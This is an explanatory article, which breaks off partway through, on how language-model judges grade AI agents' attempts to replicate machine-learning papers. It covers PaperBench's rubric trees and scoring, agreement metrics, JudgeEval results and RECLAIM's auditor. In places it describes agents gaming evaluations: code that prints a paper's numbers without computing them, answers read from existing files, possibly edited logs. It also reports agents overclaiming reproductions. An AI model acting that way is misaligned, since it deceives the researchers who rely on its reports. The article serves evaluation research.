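# How well language-model judges grade AI attempts to replicate machine-learning papers

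## How a language model grades a replication attempt

Replicating a machine-learning paper means rebuilding its method from the written description, running its experiments again and checking whether the results agree with the published ones. Researchers do this to find out which findings hold up, and in recent years they have also used it to test AI agents. An agent here is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next, often for hours. An agent that can replicate recent papers unaided can do much of the engineering in AI research, and AI developers want to know when their models reach that point.

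Replication attempts are hard to grade. A finished attempt is a folder of code, logs and result files that can't be checked against an answer key. An expert would need many hours to read the paper closely and go through the folder item by item, so most tests of this kind use another language model as the grader. Researchers call this model, together with its prompt and any tools it has, a judge. The published scores are based on the judge's grades, so their value depends on how closely those grades match an expert's.

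### What an attempt contains

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set out the design that much later work builds on or uses for comparison. OpenAI released the benchmark on April 2, 2025. It consists of 20 of the papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning selected for a talk or a "spotlight". The agent receives the paper and an addendum, a short file of clarifications from the paper's authors. It does not see the marking scheme, and it must write all the code itself because the rules bar it from using the authors' repository. It submits a code repository with a top-level script called reproduce.sh, which should regenerate the paper's results when run.

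Before grading, the benchmark's software copies the repository to a fresh machine with one graphics processor and runs the script there. The run leaves a log, reproduce.log, and any result files the code writes. Starace and colleagues added this step to distinguish results the code produces from results the agent typed into a file during its attempt. They allowed each script 12 hours, but the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that few tried to run the paper's experiments at anything like full size.

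The marking schemes for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements in total, an average of about 416 per paper, with a range of 69 to 1,963. The designers split requirements until they judged that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. Even so, expert grading took tens of hours per paper in their preliminary trials. For a cost comparison, they assumed a lower figure of 12 hours. At that rate, grading the 646 agent runs behind their published results would have taken an expert about 7,750 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

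### The rubric tree and the Replication Score

The rubric for each paper is a tree. The root is the whole task of reproducing the paper's core contributions. The level below it lists the main contributions, which are divided into parts, and so on down to leaf requirements small enough for a plain yes or no. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's original authors corrected and approved it, a process that took several weeks per paper. Every item is weighted by its importance relative to the other items under the same parent, regardless of how hard it is to achieve.

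Leaf requirements come in three types, and the type determines which files the judge sees. The counts below are sums over the 20 rubrics.

| Type of leaf | What the judge decides | Leaves | Files shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | whether the source code appears to implement the item correctly | 3,674 | documentation, source code, reproduce.sh |
| Execution | whether running reproduce.sh made the item happen | 4,076 | documentation, source code, reproduce.sh, reproduce.log |
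| Result Match | whether the outcome agrees with the paper | 566 | documentation, reproduce.sh, reproduce.log, files that the run created or changed |

One of the 20 papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget when developers update it. An attempt meets one Code Development leaf for this paper if it includes code that generates a particular set of predictions with a particular model. It meets an Execution leaf if the script evaluated one forecasting method in every configuration in a table and recorded the scores. It meets a Result Match leaf if the recorded scores reproduce the paper's finding that the method does worse on average without one of its terms.

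Starace and colleagues point out that Result Match leaves alone would be enough to define a replication, because an attempt whose results match has replicated the paper. But these leaves are the hardest to achieve, and nearly every agent would score zero on a rubric made only of them, so the other leaves give partial credit. Code Development leaves alone would be insufficient, because nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it.

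An attempt without a reproduce.sh file scores 0 on every Execution and Result Match leaf, however good its code is. Those two types make up 4,642 of the 8,316 leaves, or 56%.

To turn the marks into a score, the benchmark gives each met leaf a 1 and each unmet leaf a 0, and then works upwards. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

score of parent = (sum of weight × score over its children) ÷ (sum of the children's weights)

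The score at the root is the attempt's Replication Score. A hypothetical paper might have three branches: the method (weight 4), the main experiment (weight 5) and a side experiment (weight 1).

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight | Mark | Share of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (4) | Model and training loss | Code Development | 3 | met | 30% |
| Method (4) | Learning-rate schedule | Code Development | 1 | not met | 10% |
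| Main experiment (5) | Evaluation code | Code Development | 1 | met | 10% |
| Main experiment (5) | Training run completed | Execution | 2 | met | 20% |
| Main experiment (5) | Method beats the baseline | Result Match | 2 | not met | 20% |
| Side experiment (1) | Code for the variant | Code Development | 1 | met | 5% |
| Side experiment (1) | Variant was run | Execution | 1 | not met | 5% |

The method branch scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, the main experiment (1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 0.60 and the side experiment 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50. The root then scores (4 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.50) ÷ 10 = 0.65, a Replication Score of 65%, although the attempt met only four of the seven leaves. The last column shows each leaf's share of the final score after all the weights above it are applied. If the judge wrongly failed the leaf for the model and its loss, the score would drop by 30 points, while a wrong mark on either leaf of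 the side experiment would move it by 5. If the agent had done the same work but forgotten the script, the completed training run would no longer count and the score would fall to 45%.

The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average of the Replication Scores for its 20 papers, so a paper whose rubric has 69 leaves counts as much as one with 1,963. A mark in the shorter rubric therefore affects the overall score about 28 times as much, on average, as a mark in the longer one. The best agent in the original experiments, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

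A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the run on the fresh machine and grades only the Code Development leaves. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports its main results on this variant. Code-Dev scores are only a loose guide to scores on the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the two for attempts by OpenAI's o1 model.

### SimpleJudge, one leaf at a time

PaperBench comes with a judge called SimpleJudge. By default, it runs on the January 2025 version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, with high reasoning effort. It grades each leaf separately, starting afresh each time, in the following steps.

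1. *Filter the files.* For a Code Development or Execution leaf, the software keeps source code, documentation and configuration files and drops folders that hold no code of the agent's own, such as installed packages. For a Result Match leaf it keeps documentation and text files likely to contain tables (CSV, JSON, HTML and similar), and of the latter only those with a modification time after the start of reproduce.sh.
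2. *Check whether everything fits.* If the remaining files fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, with 10,000 tokens to spare, the software joins them all together, each under its file name, and skips the ranking. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)
3. *Rank the files by relevance.* If they do not fit, the model receives the paper, the addendum, the leaf requirement and a list of the file names, without the files' contents. It has to return the names in order of relevance to that requirement.
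4. *Fill the context window.* The software takes at most the top ten files and adds them in that order until it reaches the same limit.
5. *Grade the leaf.* The model now receives the paper, the addendum with any extra notes meant only for the judge, the selected files, reproduce.sh and, where the type calls for it, reproduce.log. It also sees the requirements that precede the leaf in the tree, for context, and the leaf itself with its type. It must first describe what a correct solution would look like, then compare the files with that description, and finally give a 0 or a 1 with its reasons.
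6. *Extract the mark.* Another model, GPT-4o in its version of August 2024, reads this answer and turns it into a 0 or 1, a short explanation and a flag for whether the answer contained a valid score at all.

These steps follow the appendix of Starace and colleagues and the prompts printed there. In the main text, Starace and colleagues write that the grading prompt contains the entire rubric. The printed prompt includes only the leaf's ancestors and preceding siblings, so the model grades with much less of the rubric than the main text describes.

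Some details of this pipeline could produce marks that are too harsh or too lenient. Step 3 ranks files by name alone, so code in a badly named file, or in the eleventh most relevant one, may never reach the grading model. Yet the grading prompt tells the model that all of the attempt's files are present, that anything that seems to be missing counts as a failure, and that it should be "strict and thorough". In a large repository, the model can therefore fail a requirement that the agent met. Result Match leaves have a similar problem, because a curve saved only as an image does not seem to pass the filter in step 1.

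Other parts of the design can lead to undeserved passes. SimpleJudge runs no code itself, and the only script executed is reproduce.sh, which is run before grading. For a Code Development leaf, the judge assesses only whether the code appears correct, so it can miss a subtle bug. For a Result Match leaf, it sees the log and the outputs but not the source code, which makes it harder to notice a program that prints the paper's numbers without computing them. Starace and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such loopholes, and that the judge, being a language model, does not always return the same mark for the same leaf. Determining whether harsh or lenient errors are more common requires a comparison with expert marks. The designers ran one, in which o3-mini reached an F1 score (explained below) of 0.83.

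### Judges that run code, and tests without a judge

Later benchmarks use agentic judges, which can open the files they choose, run code and recompute numbers, whereas SimpleJudge reads one fixed prompt per leaf. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 traces each reported number to the run that produced it and recomputes metrics from saved outputs, but never repeats the replication. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), a judge built on GPT-5.5 gets ten minutes in the agent's own workspace and may rerun the agent's code.

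A program can also grade a replication attempt, without a language-model judge, if the task ends in an answer the program can check. In *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the agent receives a paper's code and data and must get the code working and answer questions about its output, such as what accuracy a model reached after its tenth pass through the training data. To get reference answers, the researchers ran each paper's code three times by hand and computed a 95% prediction interval from the results, the range in which a further run should fall 95 times in 100. A program checks whether the agent's number lies inside that interval, and a task counts as solved only if every answer is right. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which covers astrophysics papers, works in much the same way but uses tolerances that the papers' authors supplied.

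Checking by program removes the judge's errors, but other errors remain. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the logs of strong agents on the hardest level of CORE-Bench. In a set of 45 tasks, they found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers and correct solutions marked as wrong. They also found 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file.

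The more serious limit is that a program can compare a number with a reference value but cannot tell whether code written from scratch implements the loss function in a paper's third section. Requirements of that sort, the Code Development leaves, make up about 44% of the requirements in PaperBench. Giving partial credit for open-ended work therefore takes a reader of some kind, and the practical problem is how to measure how well that reader grades.

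### Measuring agreement with experts

The usual method is to have a human expert mark the same leaf requirements as the judge and to treat the expert's marks, called expert labels, as correct. Suppose an expert marks 40 of 100 requirements as met and 60 as not met, and two hypothetical judges mark the same 100.

| | Lenient judge | Harsh judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: met, judge: pass | 36 | 28 |
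| Expert: met, judge: fail | 4 | 12 |
| Expert: not met, judge: pass | 14 | 2 |
| Expert: not met, judge: fail | 46 | 58 |
| **Requirements passed in total** | 50 | 30 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 86% |
| True-pass rate (recall) | 90% | 70% |
| False-pass rate | 23% | 3% |
| Precision | 72% | 93% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The true-pass rate, also called recall, is the share of the requirements the expert considers met that the judge also passes. For the lenient judge, it is 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-pass rate is the share of the requirements the expert considers unmet that the judge passes anyway, which is 14 of 60, or 23%, for the same judge. Precision is the share of the requirements the judge passes that the expert also considers met. The lenient judge passed 50 requirements and the expert agrees with 36 of them, so its precision is 72%.

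F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a judge cannot get a high F1 by passing everything or by passing only the few most obvious cases. The formula leaves out the requirements that both the expert and the judge marked as not met. There are 46 of these for the lenient judge, and in replication work they are often the great majority of all requirements.

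A study that covers several papers can pool all requirements and compute a single F1, or it can compute F1 for each paper and average the results. Starace and colleagues do the latter, which is called macro-averaging. The two methods can give quite different results. Suppose the lenient judge's 100 marks come from two papers. On one, with 80 requirements, it gives 34 correct passes, 8 wrong passes and 2 wrong fails, for an F1 of 0.87. On the other, with 20 requirements, it gives 2 correct passes, 6 wrong passes and 2 wrong fails, for an F1 of 0.33. The pooled F1 is still 0.80, but the macro-averaged F1 is 0.60 because the small paper counts for half of the average.

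Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. Two graders who each pass about half of the items will often agree even if neither has looked at the work. The lenient judge passes 50% of items and the expert passes 40%, so they would agree by chance at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance. With raw agreement of 0.82, it is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

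The correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. *RubricAtlas* (2026) provides an example from the grading of research reports, not replications. It compares two language-model judges, with no expert involved. Over all items, the judges agreed 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. On a set of criteria for faults that seldom occur, they agreed 99.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.39. One judge found such a fault in 262 of 25,164 cases and the other in 151, so two graders marking faults at random at those rates would agree in about 98.4% of cases.

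Marks for replication attempts can be just as lopsided. SimpleJudge gave the best agent's attempts in the original PaperBench experiments 35.4% of the credit on Code Development leaves, but 1.8% on Execution leaves and 0.7% on Result Match leaves. A judge that failed every Execution leaf without reading anything would agree with such marks nearly all the time, but its kappa would be zero.

The two judges in the table also show why no single figure is enough, since they have the same F1 but err in opposite directions. If all requirements carry equal weight, the expert's marks give the attempt a score of 40%, the lenient judge's give it 50% and the harsh judge's 30%. Raw agreement and kappa are both slightly higher for the harsh judge, even though both judges' scores are off by 10 points. Only the true-pass and false-pass rates, taken together, show whether a judge is lenient or harsh. Two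 equally good agents, one graded by each judge, would come out 20 points apart. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a re-implementation of the benchmark in an open collection of AI tests, therefore comes with the advice to use the same judge model for all the agents in a comparison. That makes the comparison fairer, but every agent's score still includes the judge's error.

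## Checking the judge against expert labels on each requirement

Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, to test the judges. On JudgeEval, o3-mini scored an F1 of 0.83, and they used the results to support their claim that SimpleJudge is "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge".

### What JudgeEval contains

JudgeEval consists of partial replications of five papers. Four are among PaperBench's 20, and the fifth comes from a small development set of NeurIPS 2024 workshop papers. Some replications started from scratch, and others from the original authors' released code, with changes. Starace and colleagues do not describe the changes or say how many replications are of each kind. They note that the original authors' code would not earn full marks, because it lacks a reproduce.sh script and is often incomplete or buggy.

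Experts graded every attempt by hand against the paper's rubric. JudgeEval counts a judge's mark on a requirement as wrong if it differs from the experts' mark.

The paper reports neither the number of attempts nor the number of labelled leaves. It names only one attempt, "rice/0", in a chart about a different experiment. RICE is a reinforcement-learning paper whose rubric has 361 leaves: 178 for Code Development, 170 for Execution and 13 for Result Match. Among the other published rubrics, the three smallest have 257 leaves in total and the three largest have 3,800, so one attempt at each of the four PaperBench papers would give between 618 and 4,161 expert labels. The development paper adds an unknown number. The "0" in "rice/0" may mean that some papers have several attempts, which would add labels, though still from only five papers.

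### Results for five judge models

Starace and colleagues ran SimpleJudge with five OpenAI models released between May 2024 and January 2025. They set the three reasoning models (o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini) to high reasoning effort. The random baseline randomly marks each leaf as met or not met. Every figure is an average over the five papers.

| Judge model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
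| Random baseline | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o-mini's F1 score is only 0.10 above the random baseline, so it would be a poor grader. GPT-4o misgrades about one leaf in four, and o3-mini about one in six. At that average rate, o3-mini would misgrade about 61 of the 361 leaves in the RICE rubric.

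The results don't establish whether o1 or o3-mini is the better judge. Their scores differ by 0.01 on every measure, and the paper reports no margins of error for JudgeEval. The margins are probably wide because each score is an average over five papers. For example, if a judge's F1 varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 0.08, the average of five would have a standard error of about 0.04. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as the default because it came close to o1 at a small fraction of the price. The 0.24 gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini is far too large to be explained by the choice of papers.

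### Why code is the hardest part to grade

The results differ a good deal by type of leaf. This table gives the F1 for each type, again averaged over papers.

| Judge model | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
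| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Every model does best on Result Match, and all but GPT-4o-mini do worst on Code Development. Starace and colleagues consider o3-mini's 0.72 on Code Development acceptable "for tracking signal", a more modest claim than they make for the judge as a whole.

A leaf from another PaperBench rubric shows why these items are difficult. The paper introduces functional reward encodings, a method in which a neural network takes in rewards as numbers. The leaf requires the code to sort each reward into one of 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A grader has to find where the network receives the reward, which may be several function calls away from the network's own file, and then check that the rescaling uses the right minimum and maximum and that the rounding comes after the multiplication. A reward at the very top of the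 range gives 32, which is a 33rd value if the bins start at 0, so a careful programmer would cap the result at 31. The capped code departs from the letter of the requirement but presumably matches its intent, so two experts could mark it differently.

An Execution leaf usually leaves more evidence. If the script trained a model, the log probably contains a line about it, and if the script crashed, the log ends in an error message. For a Result Match leaf, the judge compares recorded numbers with the ones in the paper. Often there are none recorded, and the leaf fails. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.78 on JudgeEval's Result Match leaves but stayed close to the random baseline on Execution, which suggests that many of the Result Match leaves were easy to grade for this reason.

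Stronger models also improved less at grading code than at grading the other types of requirement. Between GPT-4o and o3-mini, F1 rose by 0.12 on Execution and 0.11 on Result Match, but by only 0.04 on Code Development. GPT-4o scored slightly above o1-mini on Code Development, although o1-mini was better overall. Some of these requirements may be impossible to grade by reading alone, or the expert labels may be less reliable for this type, which would limit any judge's score. JudgeEval cannot distinguish between these explanations.

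Similar evidence comes from outside ML replication. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces RuVerBench, which has 2,458 cases in which a judge decides whether one long output from a language model meets one requirement. The outputs are research reports and coding work by agents, and judges were less reliable on the coding work.

The judge matches expert labels less well on code-development requirements, where agents earn most of their PaperBench credit. Its F1 is 0.72 on these requirements and 0.83 overall, so 0.72 is the relevant figure for scores on the Code-Dev variant.

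The 0.94 for Result Match also needs some caution, because there are few leaves of this type. The RICE rubric, for example, has 13. If an attempt met three of them and the judge wrongly failed one, the F1 for that paper would fall from 1.00 to 0.80, lowering the five-paper average by 0.04. o3-mini leads o1 by 0.06 on this type, so its lead could depend on a handful of marks.

### How the F1 is averaged, and what it hides

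Starace and colleagues say they macro-averaged across papers but give no further detail. Their tables suggest that they also averaged within each paper, taking the mean of one F1 score for the met leaves and another for the unmet leaves.

The random baseline's scores suggest that the reported F1 is the average of one F1 for met leaves and another for unmet leaves. If F1 concerned only the met leaves, the F1 for a whole batch would be a weighted average of the F1s for its parts, so it would lie between the lowest and the highest of them. The baseline scored 0.49 overall but 0.45, 0.48 and 0.46 on the three types of leaf. Averaging over papers with different mixes of leaves could in principle put the overall score above all three, but that would be a strange coincidence. Averaging over met and unmet leaves can easily do so. Suppose a judge marks 80% of leaves correctly, whether they are met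 or not, and grades 100 Code Development leaves, of which 80 are met, and 100 Execution leaves, of which 20 are met. Its F1, averaged over met and unmet leaves, is 0.74 on each type and 0.80 on all 200 together.

The same effect probably explains why o3-mini's overall score of 0.83 is higher than its scores on Code Development (0.72) and Execution (0.82), although those two types make up 93% of the leaves in PaperBench. If so, part of the overall score comes from attempts meeting some types of leaf much more often than others, which a judge can detect without grading any single type especially well.

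The averaging also affects comparisons with other studies, since an F1 on the met requirements alone measures something different from an F1 averaged over met and unmet requirements. In the earlier worked example, the lenient and the harsh judge both scored 0.80 on the first measure, but they would score 0.82 and 0.85 on the second.

A more important gap is that the published figures omit the numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails. Readers can't calculate these from the averages without the number of leaves, the share that the experts marked as met and the results for each paper. They therefore can't tell from the tables whether a judge is lenient or harsh. For example, if we assume the second averaging step and treat the five papers as one batch of 100 leaves, both columns below reproduce o1-mini's published figures exactly.

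| Hypothetical batch of 100 leaves | Harsh version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: met, judge: pass | 21 | 60 |
| Expert: met, judge: fail | 17 | 2 |
| Expert: not met, judge: pass | 2 | 17 |
| Expert: not met, judge: fail | 60 | 21 |
| **Leaves the expert passes** | 38 | 62 |
| **Leaves the judge passes** | 23 | 77 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Precision, averaged over met and unmet | 0.85 | 0.85 |
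| Recall, averaged over met and unmet | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| F1, averaged over met and unmet | 0.78 | 0.78 |

In one version the judge passes 15 leaves too few, and in the other it passes 15 too many. The uncertainty is smaller for o3-mini. On the same split of 38 and 62 leaves, and allowing each figure to be off by 0.01, it could pass more or fewer leaves than the expert, but the difference would be at most 9. Its kappa would be about 0.65.

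Anyone who runs a judge on the labelled attempts could count its errors directly, and Starace and colleagues offer JudgeEval to other researchers for testing new judges. The front page of OpenAI's *Frontier Evals*, the public repository that holds the PaperBench code, gives instructions for running the benchmark but no results for judges.

### Is the judge "a reasonable stand-in"?

The figures partly support the claim. SimpleJudge with o3-mini does far better than chance on every type of leaf, so its marks are quite informative about which requirements an attempt has met. A score that combines hundreds of marks can also be accurate despite some errors, if they don't all go the same way. Scale, a data company that runs its own AI evaluations, argues more generally that language models can reliably grade complex work if they only have to answer simple rubric questions written by people, which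 is how PaperBench uses its judge.

*ProjDevBench* (2026) reports a result in the same range for software development. It tests coding agents on whole projects and uses a language model to decide whether the submitted code breaks explicit rules in the task. The judge agreed with the majority vote of several independent human reviewers in 85.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71. This is not a replication task, and explicit rules are probably easier to check than the fidelity of code to a paper. Still, the result suggests that an error rate of about 15% was not unusual for judges of code.

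Judging whether the model can stand in for a human grader requires knowing how well a human would do, which JudgeEval does not measure. Starace and colleagues report no second grader. Their chart of accuracy against cost gives the human expert an F1 of 1.0 because they treat the expert labels as perfect. They acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert, but this is true by definition, since any disagreement counts against the judge. A judge with 83% accuracy would be clearly worse than a second expert if two experts working separately agreed on 97% of the leaves, but nearly as good if they agreed on 85%, and the published results are compatible with both.

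*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tests agents on reusing neuroscience datasets, shows the value of a second human grader. The ratings of its two human evaluators correlated at 0.61. Judge agents' ratings correlated with the first evaluator's at only about 0.25 without a reference solution, and at about 0.50 with a solution worked out by a person. With a single evaluator, readers could not have told whether 0.50 was poor or close to the best achievable. The comparison also shows that human evaluators can disagree substantially about agent work. The study used ratings rather than PaperBench's yes-or-no marks, so the size of that disagreement doesn't carry over to PaperBench.

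Starace and colleagues graded the attempts and also designed the benchmark's rubrics and judge. They would have known what each requirement was supposed to mean, which is a good reason to trust their labels. But because they also wrote the judge's instructions, their labels and those instructions may reflect the same assumptions, which an outside expert might not share. They do not state whether the graders had seen the judge's marks, or whether they used the same attempts to refine the judge's prompt. If they did, the judge's score of 0.83 is likely to be somewhat higher than it would be on new attempts.

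The attempts in JudgeEval are also a problem, because they can differ from the agent attempts a judge normally grades. Code adapted from the original authors' release keeps their structure and many of their settings, whereas an agent's typical attempt has plausible code for some components and nothing for others. The difficult cases for a judge are those where code looks right but is wrong, and it is unclear how many of these JudgeEval includes. Starace and colleagues also call for future tests of judges on attempts designed to fool them.

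On real agent output, o3-mini must wrongly pass far fewer Execution leaves than JudgeEval suggests. In the reconstruction above, it wrongly passes between 10% and 21% of unmet leaves. At that rate, the best agent would have earned at least 10% of the credit for Execution leaves, but it earned 1.8%. The judge presumably does better here because most of the unmet leaves are obvious failures, and its accuracy on Execution leaves may well be higher than 83%. The agent does meet a few of these leaves, but JudgeEval gives no reliable estimate of how many of those the judge misses.

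The attempts' total scores seem less unusual. The judge gave one of them, "rice/0", a Replication Score of 0.25, about the same as the highest score of any agent run on the RICE paper in the original experiments (0.245, by o1). Starace and colleagues show the human graders' score for this attempt only as a line in a chart, without the number, so it can't serve as a precise check on the judge.

Finally, five papers is a small sample for a benchmark whose rubrics vary so much. Code Development makes up 95% of the leaves in the rubric for the paper about forgotten examples. Execution makes up 92% in the largest rubric, for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, and Result Match makes up 41% in the rubric for a paper on image-generating models. Because SimpleJudge's F1 differs between these types, it is likely to be much more accurate on some of the papers than on others. The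 benchmark paper doesn't list results for each one, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### No published score for a newer judge

There appear to be no published JudgeEval results for any model newer than o3-mini, which dates from January 2025. The re-implementation of *PaperBench* in Inspect Evals is still labelled "work in progress", reports no JudgeEval score and points users to the original judge model. Its judge works only with OpenAI models because of the way it counts tokens, so testing Claude or Gemini would first require changing the code.

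Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, examined rubrics that language models write for paper reproduction, seeking a way around the expert labour that makes benchmarks like PaperBench hard to extend. But a judge can still apply a good rubric inaccurately, and the accuracy of newer judges on PaperBench's leaf requirements remains an open question.

Evidence from other tasks gives some reason to expect improvement. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests whether agents follow written instructions for using a skill. Its judge is GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On 941 decisions about attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at 50 tasks, two runs of the judge disagreed with a human on 3.6% and 3.4% of decisions (kappa about 0.90). The two runs disagreed with each other on 3.3%, almost as often as with the human. These results are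 much better than o3-mini's, but the model is newer, the judge can use tools and the task is different, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The judge was again compared with only one human reference.

Newer models do not always match human graders more closely. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on replicating studies in the social and behavioural sciences, a task closer to ML replication than following a skill is. It includes human grades for 128 checkpoints covering the design, execution and interpretation of the replications. GPT-4o's grades correlated with the human grades at 0.66, and GPT-5's at 0.53. *ReplicatorBench* therefore uses the older GPT-4o as its main judge and GPT-5 only as a check. With 128 checkpoints, the gap could be partly due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that replacing o3-mini with a current model would raise the 0.83.

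## Blind expert regrading of whole attempts

JudgeEval tests a judge on single requirements from five papers. Researchers can also validate a judge by having people regrade whole attempts without seeing its grades, then comparing the final verdicts. The main example for ML replication is RECLAIM, a benchmark Salunkhe and colleagues released in September 2026. Three people regraded all 396 attempts that had started, and the judge's verdicts had an F1 of 0.82 against theirs.

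### How RECLAIM's auditor grades an attempt

RECLAIM consists of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance one result that an agent has to reproduce. This "match target" comes from the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's central claim. One paper, for example, proposes a way to tune the prompts of a model that handles images and text, and its target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite photographs. For 62 papers, the agent's number must fall within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5% of the published value if there is none. For most of the others, it has to beat a baseline (21 papers) or clear a threshold (14).

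Unlike in PaperBench, agents may use whatever the authors released. The benchmark has 34 papers with code, data and trained model weights, 33 without the weights and 33 without the code. Four agents, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, attempted each paper once. Four of the 400 planned attempts never started.

The judge, which Salunkhe and colleagues call an auditor, is Claude Sonnet 5. It works in the attempt's folder for up to 25 rounds and can list and read files, run shell commands and write new files. It is instructed to treat the agent's final report as unverified claims. It traces the reported numbers to their source, recomputes doubtful ones, and checks whether the agent used the right data, settings and scale. It then gives a score from 0 to 10, which determines the verdict.

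| Score | What the auditor found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The right experiment, a result that meets the target, no faults, and random variation controlled by a fixed seed or by averaging | reproduced |
| 9 | The same, but from a single run without a fixed seed | reproduced |
| 8 | A result that meets the target, with minor faults or with one larger deviation that demonstrably doesn't change the measured quantity | reproduced |
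| 7 | A near miss, or a result that meets the target but with an unresolved deviation from the paper's procedure | partial |
| 6 | The right quantity, clearly off target | partial |
| 2–5 | An honest attempt that diverged, broke down or ran out of resources | not reproduced |
| 1 | No evidence that anything ran | unverifiable |
| 0 | A breach of integrity, such as a number copied from the paper | disqualified |

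The grading software enforces two further rules that the auditor can't override. Any severe integrity fault sets the score to 0. If the auditor gives 6 or more but also reports that it could not verify that the code ran, the score drops to 1.

The auditor judged 73 of the 400 attempts to be reproductions. The agents claimed 128, and their claims poorly predicted the auditor's verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions and the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor found 27.

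### The regrade of 396 attempts

The three graders split the 396 attempts, so each attempt has one human score. They used the same folder, target and rubric as the auditor but did not see its score or verdict. If we treat their verdicts as correct, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts have an F1 of 0.82.

This design avoids a weakness of JudgeEval, whose labelled attempts may differ from those that a judge normally grades. Salunkhe and colleagues validated the auditor on the attempts by four agents on 100 papers that produced their published results. But they report only the F1, not the numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails, how closely the 0-to-10 scores agreed, or what the graders and the auditor disagreed about. As with JudgeEval, readers therefore can't tell whether the judge is harsh or lenient.

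The distribution of audit scores includes 25 attempts without a grade, although only four never started. People scored the other 21, and the paper doesn't explain how the comparison treated them.

Many of the disagreements are probably over whether an attempt deserves a 7 or an 8. Of the 73 attempts that the auditor passed, 52 received an 8, the lowest passing score, so scoring any of them one point lower would have changed its verdict to "partial". The choice between 7 and 8 depends on whether a deviation from the paper's procedure affects the measured quantity, and two careful people can easily disagree about that.

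One of the attempts that scored 8 shows how this can happen. The paper proposes a change to how a language model scales the signals between its layers. The target for the attempt was a perplexity of 25.76 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The agent found that the released code never applied the method because of a letter-case mismatch in a setting. It fixed the error, trained the model and measured 24.93. It also trained the baseline without the method, which reached 25.07. The method therefore improved on the baseline by only 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper. The auditor noted the smaller gap as a disclosed deviation, due to a single training run for each version, and passed the attempt.

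A grader who cares mainly about the published number would agree with the auditor, but one who cares about the claim that the method helps might not. The target can't settle this because, if the default tolerance of 5% applies, any perplexity between about 24.5 and 27.0 meets it, including the agent's baseline and the paper's own baseline of 26.73. Human graders who follow the same rubric face the same problem, so the regrade measures how consistently people and the auditor apply the rubric and can't be used to find faults in it.

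The auditor and the human grader also see the same evidence. Agents can write to the folder that holds their command logs, and Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that no check would detect an edited log. An agent that falsified its logs could fool both, and the comparison would count the result as agreement.

At least one of the 73 passes looks wrong. After the audit, another language model read the attempts and labelled each with its main cause of failure. This second model found that, in one attempt the auditor had passed, the agent had measured its number on a related set of model weights instead of the set the target specifies. Salunkhe and colleagues reviewed the case and kept both the label and the pass.

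### Why 0.82 and 0.83 measure different things

Salunkhe and colleagues compare their own 0.82 with PaperBench's F1 of 0.83, but the two figures come from different calculations on different units.

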